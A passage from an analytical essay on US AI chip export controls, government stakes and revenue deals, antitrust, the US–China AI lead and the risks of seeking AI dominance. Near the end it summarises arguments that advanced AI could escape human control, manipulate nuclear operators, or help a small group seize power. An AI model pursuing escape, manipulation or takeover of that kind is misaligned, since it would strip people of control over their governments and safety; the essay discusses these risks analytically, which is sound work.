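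The results for the Soviet Union offer some support to defenders of American power. Soviet interventions were associated with a fall of about two-thirds in imports from the United States, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 85%. Total imports again showed no clear change. Both superpowers redirected trade towards themselves or away from their rival, but the Soviet effect on American trade was probably larger. Supporters of free markets still have good reason to prefer American influence, but also to watch how it affects government purchasing. Governments now buy AI for their armies, tax offices and hospitals, and a dominant bloc could pressure them over these purchases without staging a coup.

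### Control of the hubs

A state can also coerce others through networks that private companies built. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A bank wants to use the messaging service that other banks already use, so the most popular service gets more popular still. Most of these hubs are in rich democracies, above all the United States. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways:

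- The panopticon effect. The government collects information as it passes through the hub, and so learns what its adversaries are doing.
- The chokepoint effect. The government cuts its adversaries off from the hub, or punishes those who let them use it.

A government with authority over the hub also needs domestic laws and institutions that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman compare financial messaging with the internet. If the United States and its allies agreed, they could both watch financial messaging traffic and exclude a country from the network. The United States could watch internet traffic without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

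Allies can suffer from this power too. When President Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, many of the sanctions he reimposed applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in the United States. France's finance minister objected that America was not the "economic policeman of the planet". Many European companies left Iran anyway, because they could not risk losing access to American finance.

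Farrell and Newman do not expect the same thing in markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. This helps explain why only some parts of AI are vulnerable. The best chips are an excellent chokepoint because they depend on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. When a developer publishes a trained model for anyone to download, known as an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies, so it makes a poor chokepoint.

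### Export controls and countries in the middle

The US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Chinese companies responded by renting such chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, with imports far out of proportion to the size of their economies.

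In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap, which Anthropic had complained about in May. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such customers.

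The US export rules for advanced AI chips let the government monitor who uses the chips as well as restrict who can buy them. Suppliers have to keep records of a data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the data centre won't provide the information, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

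The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. About 40 countries already faced such requirements, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israel's chip designers cannot qualify for the "authorized" status open to designers in many allied countries, so those without a separate approval face immediate disruption.

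The security case for these restrictions is serious. A chip that can train a medical model can also train a model to find weaknesses in a power grid, and the buyer decides which after the sale. Renting a chip gives the customer much the same capability while the rental lasts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. If the original ban is justified, it makes little sense to let the same Chinese company use the same chips in Malaysia.

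Supporters of free trade have long accepted exceptions for defence. Adam Smith approved of England's Navigation Acts, which kept foreign ships out of much of the country's trade, because he thought defence "of much more importance than opulence". A restriction on chips would be good for free trade overall if it prevented domination by a state that would close far more of the world's markets.

However, the rule does harm beyond the sales it blocks. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor needs a licence for its chips, while an American-owned one nearby is exempt if monthly reports are filed. Washington can argue that American companies are easier to inspect and punish, but the exemption still helps them win Malaysian customers. A security measure can thus redirect trade much as CIA influence did.

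The rule may also affect trade unrelated to chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. A country that disagrees with American policy towards China could then lose sales of furniture or rubber gloves.

Finally, businesses can't easily plan around rules that change so often. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally abolished it in November 2026. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the government now takes the position that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Companies had already arranged their business around an apparent gap in the rules that allowed such rentals.

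### Selling permission

Washington has also charged for exceptions to its controls. In April 2025 it barred Nvidia from selling the H20 chip to China, then relented after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from such sales. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% cut. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers that Trump first asked for 50%, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%.

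The government collects the money by having chips made in Taiwan travel to China through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff when they arrive. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests the government uses a tariff because American law forbids charging a fee for an export licence, and a tariff may avoid that ban.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the other conditions. Independent laboratories in the United States must test the chips, and Chinese buyers must have procedures for screening customers. Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the company ships to American customers for use in the United States, and exports must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to Americans. The first two conditions are about security, while the last two also favor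 American buyers over Chinese ones.

The payment is hard to reconcile with the security argument. A 25% tariff doesn't make H200s safe to sell if they would seriously help the Chinese army, and there is little reason to restrict them if they wouldn't. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected similarly to the earlier H20 deal, complaining that the government was gambling with national security to raise money.

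A better defence than the revenue is that each chip may do a little harm to American security, too little to justify a ban but enough to justify a tax, as with pollution. Such a tax should depend on the harm, but the rate moved from 50% to 25% without anyone learning anything new about the harm. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, offered another defence, that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". The market position of American companies may matter for security in the long run, but those companies would make this argument whether or not it did.

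The revenue is small in any case. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related products in the quarter that ended in October 2026. A quarter of that is $600 million, less than the federal government spends in an hour.

China then made the deal mostly irrelevant by restricting imports itself. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese companies had to keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, and Nvidia had stopped shipping more. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. A country that has been cut off once has good reason to build its own supply even when the other side offers to sell again, so using a chokepoint can keep trade closed after the original controls loosen.

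### Governments as shareholders and salesmen

The American government now owns part of a leading chipmaker as well as regulating the industry. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of Intel, mostly in exchange for grants the company was already due to receive. The security argument for the deal was that the United States depends dangerously on factories in Taiwan, and that Intel is the American company with the best chance of making comparable chips at home.

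That dependence is real, and a share of the profits may be a better deal for taxpayers than a grant. The stake came without a board seat, but the same government sets tariffs on chips, buys them for its army and decides where Intel's competitors may sell theirs. Even if officials never favour Intel, a customer has to consider whether buying from a rival will hurt its standing with the government. Smaller companies without a government shareholder may also find it harder to raise money if investors expect the government to rescue Intel.

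Washington has also begun to organise AI sales abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia in its programme for exporting American "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's name for advanced AI. Each offers foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that the consortia get priority for export licences, help with federal financing and support from American diplomats. Other groups can apply to offer only the parts a particular customer needs.

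A foreign government can choose among these packages, and 33 consortia are far from a monopoly, but Washington has vetted every package. Membership of the export programme brings priority for licences, which is valuable only because the controls make licences hard to get. A French company with a good model but no place in a consortium could lose a sale in Indonesia to a slightly worse American model that comes with chips and a licence.

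*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. This makes sense for taxpayers, because there is no reason to subsidise a sale that would happen without help. It would also make the programme more political, because officials would concentrate on changing what foreign countries buy.

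Trade within the bloc may become easier. In August 2026 the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Economists say a bloc creates trade when its members buy from each other what they would otherwise have made more expensively at home, and diverts trade when they buy from each other what they could have bought more cheaply outside. Easing the flow of chipmaking materials between Japan and the United States probably mostly creates trade. Pressing Thailand to refuse a cheap Chinese AI system diverts it, and only the security benefit can justify that.

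### Why a few companies lead in AI

Free markets also need competition at home, but frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) favours large companies, most obviously because a developer must pay for training before it has any customers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that training a leading model costs $2 billion, that the model is out of date after a year, and that each customer pays $100 a year more than it costs to serve them. The developer needs 20 million customers to break even, so a market of 50 million has room for two such companies but not three. If training costs rise tenfold, there is still room for two if the market also grows tenfold, but not even for one if the market only doubles.

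The number of companies that can survive therefore depends on whether demand for AI grows as fast as the cost of training. Investors can keep more of them going for years by covering their losses, but probably not forever.

Chips are another barrier. The five American companies that hold most of the world's AI compute include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which develop their own models. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A new developer may have to rent computers from a competitor, or from a competitor's largest shareholder, and the company renting them out will learn roughly how fast the developer is growing.

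AI may also help to improve AI. A company can use its best model for its own research before selling it, and the better the model is at research, the more the company gains by keeping it back. The leader's real advantage could then be greater than competitors can tell from its public products. If this effect is strong, it matters more than the cost of training, because even a rival that can afford a training run can't buy a research tool that isn't for sale.

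### Signs of competition

So far, the AI market looks more like a contest among a few rich companies than a monopoly, and prices have fallen quickly. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, a model as good as the original ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. But better technology may explain as much of the drop as competition does, and the drop doesn't show that the newest models are cheap or that several companies will keep offering them.

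New companies have also reached the frontier. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within two years its models competed with the leaders'. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, surprised the industry in January 2025 with an open-weight reasoning model close to the best American ones. But xAI had the backing of the world's richest man, and DeepSeek had the backing of a hedge fund. Their success shows that incumbents can't keep out a well-funded rival, not that anyone with a good idea can compete.

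Open-weight models probably do the most to limit monopoly. If a company charges too much, its customers can download a free model and run it on rented chips. Even a slightly worse free model limits prices, as long as customers would rather switch than pay. This limit is weakest for tasks where the best model is much better than the second best, such as difficult research. It also depends on somebody continuing to pay for training and give away the result. If a developer stops publishing, its users are left with a model that slowly goes out of date.

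Much of this pressure on American companies comes from China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba have published some of the strongest open-weight models. This complicates the claim that democratic dominance protects free markets, because American customers would lose some of their cheapest alternatives if export controls left Chinese developers far behind. Other democracies could fill the gap, and American companies could publish more of their own models, but neither is certain.

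### Antitrust during a race

Antitrust law lets governments block mergers, stop dominant companies from shutting out rivals and, in extreme cases, break companies up. Dominant companies can use a race with China to argue against such measures. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, a photographer captured his notes. If anyone suggested breaking up Facebook, he had prepared to answer that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies.

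The argument has some basis. If only two or three American companies can afford to train the best models, splitting one of them might leave fewer that can. A larger company can also spread the cost of training over more customers. But a dominant company can use the same argument against almost any restriction for as long as China has a technology industry.

von Thun and Stienon, in *Fighting for Democracy Amid the AI Race*, warn that governments trying to win may let a few corporations consolidate control of critical technology, and so undermine the democratic values that the technology is supposed to defend. They want industrial policy to have democratic control of the economy as one of its aims from the beginning. In practice, that could mean that a company receiving public money or priority for licences must offer its computing power to competitors on fair terms.

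American policy seems to be going the other way. According to ITHome, the Wall Street Journal has reported that the administration plans to publish a list of more than 25 "AI National Champions", possibly including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to help them win customers abroad. The listed companies can still compete fiercely with one another, but the list puts American companies left off it at risk, because they have to compete against rivals that their own government is promoting. Officials may also hesitate to sue a company the same year they name it a national champion.

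The Cold War suggests that a country can enforce antitrust law against an important technology company without losing to a rival country. In 1956 the American government made AT&T, whose laboratories had invented the transistor, license its existing patents to other companies free of charge. In 1982 AT&T agreed to break itself up. The Defense Department sided with AT&T both times, arguing in the early 1980s that a breakup would endanger national security. The United States did not fall behind the Soviet Union in electronics or telephones, and many of the companies that later led the computer industry built on technology that AT&T had to share.

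AI may leave less time for antitrust cases. The case that ended in AT&T's breakup began in 1974 and took more than seven years to settle. A similar case against an AI company could outlast several generations of models, and if AI speeds up its own development, the company might be much harder to challenge by the end of the case than at the start. Regulators would do better to act early, for example by blocking exclusive deals for chips or stopping cloud companies from buying the developers who rent from them.

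## Whether an AI lead can be turned into lasting dominance

The United States leads China in AI by some months. To become dominant, it would have to turn that lead into weapons or wealth that no rival could match, and then stop rivals from catching up. The usual account of how this would happen has five steps, and each could fail.

| Step | How it is supposed to work | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
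| More compute, better models | The bloc with more chips trains better models and runs more copies of them | Rivals smuggle or rent chips, copy methods, or learn to do more with fewer chips |
| Faster AI research | The best models do the work of AI researchers and build still better models | New ideas get harder to find, or experiments need more chips than anyone has |
| Weapons | Much better AI designs arms that rivals cannot counter | Factories are too slow, or nuclear retaliation still works |
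| Industry and growth | AI and robots multiply the leader's output | The technology leaks abroad, or businesses are slow to adopt it |
| Lasting control | The leader uses its power to keep everyone else behind | Rivals attack first, or the leader loses control of its AI |

The argument that a lead can become lasting dominance rests mostly on AI speeding up AI research. Without that speedup, a lead of a few months stays the same length. If AI does all of a company's research, a better model amounts to a larger research staff. Progress then accelerates if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles what the models can do with a given number of chips, because each doubling of effort takes less time than the last. If the gain is less than a doubling, each doubling of effort takes longer, even though the staff keeps growing.

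A shortage of chips could also slow research. Anthropic points out that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take a lot of compute, and concludes that the side with more compute will also get better algorithms. That is probably right, but the same need for compute means that a million AI systems doing research in one data centre might spend much of their time waiting for results.

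### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months, mainly because people measure different things.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long ago American models reached the best Chinese model's current score. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. Its nine tests included two with questions that developers could not have trained on. CAISI is independent of the AI companies but belongs to one of the competing governments, so Epoch AI's similar figure makes its finding more credible.

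The gap may have narrowed in early 2026. Epoch AI finds that since January, the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but this finding doesn't directly compare the two countries.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced an open-weight model called Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites. Other results were less flattering. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it together and found it far behind the leading American models at attacking software, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The size of that gap is uncertain, because CAISI based the model's overall cyber score on a single set of 41 tasks. Even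 on the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, by the count of the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

The smallest estimates of the US lead compare test scores instead of dates. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March and said that the gap had "effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reports. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Percentages like these can understate the gap when both models score near the top of the scale. DeepSeek fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic 16.6, so DeepSeek's shortfall was about 14% larger.

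By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Anthropic's newest model scored 65 on an index that averages many tests, and the best Chinese model scored 47, though part of the widening comes from new tests added to the index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that China could soon be nine months behind. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months, but that estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cyber skills.

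The independent evidence therefore best supports a gap of four to eight months. Anthropic's statement in May that American models were at least several months ahead is consistent with that estimate. Anthropic also said that better policy might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, but this is a forecast, and the company has a stake in the outcome. The lower end of that range has a precedent, since Epoch AI has recorded a gap of 14 months, though the average gap was half as long.

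### Whether chip controls preserve the lead

The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, yet Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones throughout. Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, thinks this casts doubt on the controls. He credits China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers who have learned to get more out of Chinese chips. But nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, and Chinese companies might have caught up if they had been able to get all the chips they wanted.

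There are some signs that Chinese companies would have done better without American export controls. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints, and that an executive at a cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These executives may exaggerate to get chips, but they have little reason to flatter American policy. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, has found signs that four Chinese companies trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. This suggests that Chinese companies badly want the chips the controls are meant to withhold.

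Washington's November 2026 rule against renting such chips to Chinese companies abroad will be a better test. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, and about a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, because data centres abroad group them in much larger clusters. ChinaTalk expects the rule to add six months to the American lead, but only if the Commerce Department enforces it, which is uncertain.

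A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose China loses a third of its best compute and its supply doubles every year. To recover, the supply must grow by half, which takes about seven months. If the supply triples every year, recovery takes between four and five months. In both cases the rule delays China once, and the lead then stops growing. To keep lengthening it, the United States would have to slow the growth of China's chip supply year after year.

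Chinese chipmakers will have trouble filling the gap soon. By the makers' figures, Nvidia's Rubin chip does 17 to 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. China's cheap electricity helps it run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips, as the researcher Zilan Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian also doubts that returning scientists will close the gap, since 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

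Early reports suggest that the rule has had an effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has postponed releases for lack of chips, and a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres have spare capacity. Two weeks of news reports can't show whether the effect will last. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and if enough companies do the same, the United States will have less to withhold.

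### What a lag of months amounts to

The research group METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. If this length doubles every four months, roughly its recent pace, a rival that is L months behind can handle tasks 2^(−L/4) times as long as the leader's.

| Rival's lag | Length of task, compared with the leader's | If the leader's AI can do 64-hour tasks |
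|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1/2 | 32 hours |
| 8 months | 1/4 | 16 hours |
| 12 months | 1/8 | 8 hours |
| 24 months | 1/64 | 1 hour |

These fractions would shrink if AI research sped up. If the length doubled every month, a rival six months behind would reach only 1/64 of the leader's length, so a lead as short as today's could become very important.

But AI that can do tasks 64 times as long doesn't make a country 64 times as powerful. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and its measure is based on AI succeeding half the time, which is too unreliable for a weapon. A rival could also split a 64-hour project into one-hour pieces and have people check and combine the results, which would be slower but might work. The rival may have more factories or use its AI in more places. And for many purposes, a country only needs AI that is good enough. A drone that can find its target without a radio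 link is useful even if the enemy's AI can design a better drone.

Task length can also understate a lead. Some problems can't be split into smaller pieces, and the weaker AI may be useless on them until it catches up. If only the leader's AI can find a particular kind of flaw in military networks, the leader may be able to attack networks that the rival can't defend.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

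A bloc might also become dominant without threatening anybody, by growing faster than everyone else. Tom Davidson considers this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. He supposes that AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on building more of them, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy grew. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

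In Davidson's simplest model, a country that starts with output Y₀ has output Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant. Its growth rate is k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If two economies start with 60% and 40% of world output, the larger one has 86% by the time it has grown tenfold, and 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold. If both instead grew exponentially at the same rate, their shares would never change. The equation can't hold forever, because it eventually makes output infinite, but it shows how a modest economic lead could become overwhelming.

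Trade makes lasting dominance harder for a single country to achieve. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it, so a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States past half. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight would give the United States just over 70% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

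Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. China and Japan caught up quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell to the rest of the world, where most factories and workers are. German workers might use American AI to learn how to build better robots in their own factories, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that make Americans richer.

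He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a strong, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He describes two ways this could happen. The United States and its allies might extend their chip controls to leave authoritarian countries behind, or a small group might seize power in the United States and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. The second possibility should trouble defenders of democratic dominance, because a coup would remove two obstacles to economic dominance found in a working democracy, companies' lobbying for permission to sell abroad and voters' desire to be richer.

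Success could also divide the winners. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared commitment to democracy might prevent this, because no smaller group would have a similar cause to unite it.

An economic lead could become permanent if the leader claimed resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output when industry in space became practical might capture most of the rest, and keep its advantage even after others had matched its technology. Davidson leaves military responses out of his analysis, but a country that expected to become permanently irrelevant would have a strong reason to fight while it still could.

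### Inventing AI and putting it to use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first to invent a technology makes a country the most powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers change the balance of power by spreading through whole economies, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. Germany led in industrial chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, in Ding's view because its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts faster. A century later, Japan pulled ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips, while American businesses made wider use of computers.

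If Ding is right, the best model gives little advantage to a country whose hospitals, factories and army don't use it. According to JPMorganChase, the American government's strategy concentrates on the most advanced models, while the Chinese government's increasingly focuses on deployment at scale. China won't necessarily succeed, since Ding found in earlier work that it ranked much lower at spreading technology through its economy than at inventing it.

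His examples may be less relevant if AI can help companies adopt it. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, whereas advanced AI might retrain the staff, rewrite the software and eventually build the robots. Adoption would then be fast and depend on having the best AI. That may happen, but companies still have to do most of this work themselves. As long as they do, wider use could easily outweigh a six-month lead.

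### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Nuclear weapons could stop a bloc with an AI lead from dominating the countries that have them, but Amodei is not sure that deterrence would hold against powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggests it might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or launch cyberattacks on the satellites that detect missile launches. It might also let one country take over another through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that there was never an obvious moment to retaliate. He grants that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

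Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are more confident in deterrence. Their Foreign Affairs essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) stresses that a disarming attack would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and AI has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is only 60%. If the chance of finding each submarine rises to 99%, the chance of finding all ten is 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of losing several cities. The rival could make the search harder by adding submarines, mobile missiles and decoys.

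The submarines' chances of survival might not be independent, because a breakthrough in sensors could reveal them all at once. Millions of AI scientists might make such a breakthrough. But the attacker couldn't test its plan on the whole enemy force beforehand, so it would have to trust its AI's assessment that nothing had been missed, which a cautious government probably wouldn't do. This offers some protection against dominance, though less than most people would like, because it depends on whoever controls the AI being cautious.

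### Why a rival might act first

In a security dilemma, a state that makes itself safer often makes others feel less safe, and their response can leave everyone worse off. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. The same data centre can be used to find flaws in a power grid's software to fix them or to exploit them, and satellite photographs of the building would not show which.

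Washington sees the November rule as closing a loophole, but China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to take "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI company Scale, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a nuclear power would try to stop a rival from building AI capable of dominating it. It would start with spying, go on to covert hacking to spoil the rival's training runs, and if necessary attack power plants or data centres, in the extreme case with missiles. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. They advise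 against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would notice it and respond.

Critics doubt that sabotage would deter as reliably as nuclear weapons do. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison in a RAND commentary soon after the paper appeared. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that MAIM needs clearer red lines. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to attack first, based on only a partial view of a rival's research. If progress suddenly sped up, spies might report it too late. Sabotage might also only delay a project, since a company can store copies of its models and methods in many places. Bombing a data centre in Texas could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

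Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that even an unreliable threat of attack gives the leader a reason to hold back. That seems right, so an attempt at dominance could end in restraint or in war. The risk of attack also depends on how much the rival has to fear. A government that expects to be a year behind will probably accept that, while one that expects permanent subjection may decide that war is less bad. An attempt at dominance therefore becomes more dangerous as rivals become more convinced that AI would make it last.

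### A race that both sides could lose

Even a bloc that nobody attacked might lose control of its own AI. Max Tegmark, who called the coalition strategy fundamentally flawed, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that if the West races to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people), China will race too, and both will neglect safety. He thinks they are closer to building such AI than to knowing how to control it, so the side that finishes first would lose control along with everyone else. He therefore calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race.

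He is especially critical of current safety training, which he thinks mostly teaches models not to say bad things without stopping them from wanting bad things. He also expects the first general AI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and says research on controlling such combinations has barely begun. Amodei agrees that AI could escape human control but expects to prevent it. Neither can prove the other wrong yet, because nobody has built the AI they disagree about.

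Tegmark says that the only winning move is not to play, but whether that is true for one country acting alone depends on what its rival does. In an example with made-up values, winning the race is worth 50, losing it is worth −50, both sides holding back is worth 0, and loss of control is worth −100 for everyone. The chance of losing control if anyone builds the AI is p. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 50 − 150p on average, which is worse than holding back whenever p is more than one in three. If the rival races, holding back is worth −50 − 50p, while racing with an even chance of winning is worth −100p, so racing is better unless loss of control is certain.

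Two governments could both think that an AI has a 50% chance of escaping control, both prefer that nobody build it, and still race to build it because neither trusts the other to stop. But if a second country joining the race makes disaster much more likely, a country can be better off staying out even when its rival goes ahead.

Tegmark wants countries to concentrate on what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use for particular goals such as discovering drugs or preventing road deaths. Each government would hold AI to safety standards like those for aircraft and medicines, and would keep general AI off the market until its makers could show with numbers that it was safe. He thinks both countries would adopt such rules out of self-interest. But a government that puts p at 5% would see less to gain from them than he does, and might worry more about falling behind.

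### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei answers people who fear a race by arguing that a larger lead would let democracies slow down. In September 2026 he wrote that their ability to do so "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries. With an eight-month lead, the United States could pause for at most eight months before China overtook it, and for less if Chinese companies kept copying American models.

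How a bloc gets this lead matters a great deal. It can speed up its own research, which brings dangerous AI sooner and leaves less time to learn to control it, or it can slow its rival down by withholding chips. Tegmark's argument is strong against speeding up but weaker against chip controls, which delay the second-place project without hurrying the leader. Controls may still make the rival less willing to cooperate on safety, although Anthropic expects that talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage.

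A lead also improves safety only if the leader at some point uses it to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Tests had shown China behind for the past year, but people still worried about its electricity, its engineers or its popular open-weight models. Qian thinks most of these are unimportant for a temporary slowdown, and expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. A government that intended to use its lead for safety could say beforehand how many months would be enough and whose tests would count. If it doesn't, a 12-month lead may seem as inadequate as a six-month one, since China will always be better at something.

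## How a dominant democracy could lose its own democracy

A democracy that builds overwhelming AI power to keep foreign dictators out could end up with a ruler of its own whom nobody can remove. James Madison raised a similar worry in June 1787, when he told the convention drafting the American constitution that the means of defence against foreign danger had been "always the instruments of tyranny at home". He thought liberty would not long survive alongside a permanent army and an overgrown executive.

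Madison was arguing for a stronger union. He expected that if the American states split up, each would arm against its neighbours, as European kingdoms did. Defenders of democratic dominance can cite him, because a bloc without rivals would have less reason to keep a large army. But a bloc that became dominant through AI would have to build the weapons first, and it would still have them afterwards.

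### The garrison state that never came

The political scientist Harold Lasswell updated this worry in his 1941 article "The Garrison State". Bombers could now reach any city, so whole populations had to organise for war. He thought this might gradually lead "specialists on violence" to take over from businessmen and politicians. They would need to be good at engineering, management and propaganda as well as fighting. They would keep the public afraid and make everyone work, and elections would become a ceremony or disappear. Lasswell meant this as a possibility to watch for.

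The United States then spent four decades in the kind of danger he had described without becoming a garrison state. Aaron Friedberg explains why in his book *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000). Americans distrusted central government, and the constitution gave opponents of a larger state many chances to block it. Congress rejected Truman's plan for universal military training and let conscription lapse in 1973. Military spending fell from about 14% of national output in 1953 to about 5% in the late 1970s. The federal government bought weapons from private companies instead of planning the economy. Friedberg thinks this restraint helped the United States win the Cold War, since the Soviet state had fewer limits on it and exhausted itself.

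The record has exceptions, such as the FBI's spying on Martin Luther King. Still, Friedberg's explanation is convincing, and it depends on the government needing things that people could refuse to provide.

| What the Cold War state needed | Who could refuse | How AI might weaken the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Young men, their families and voters | Machines replace conscripts |
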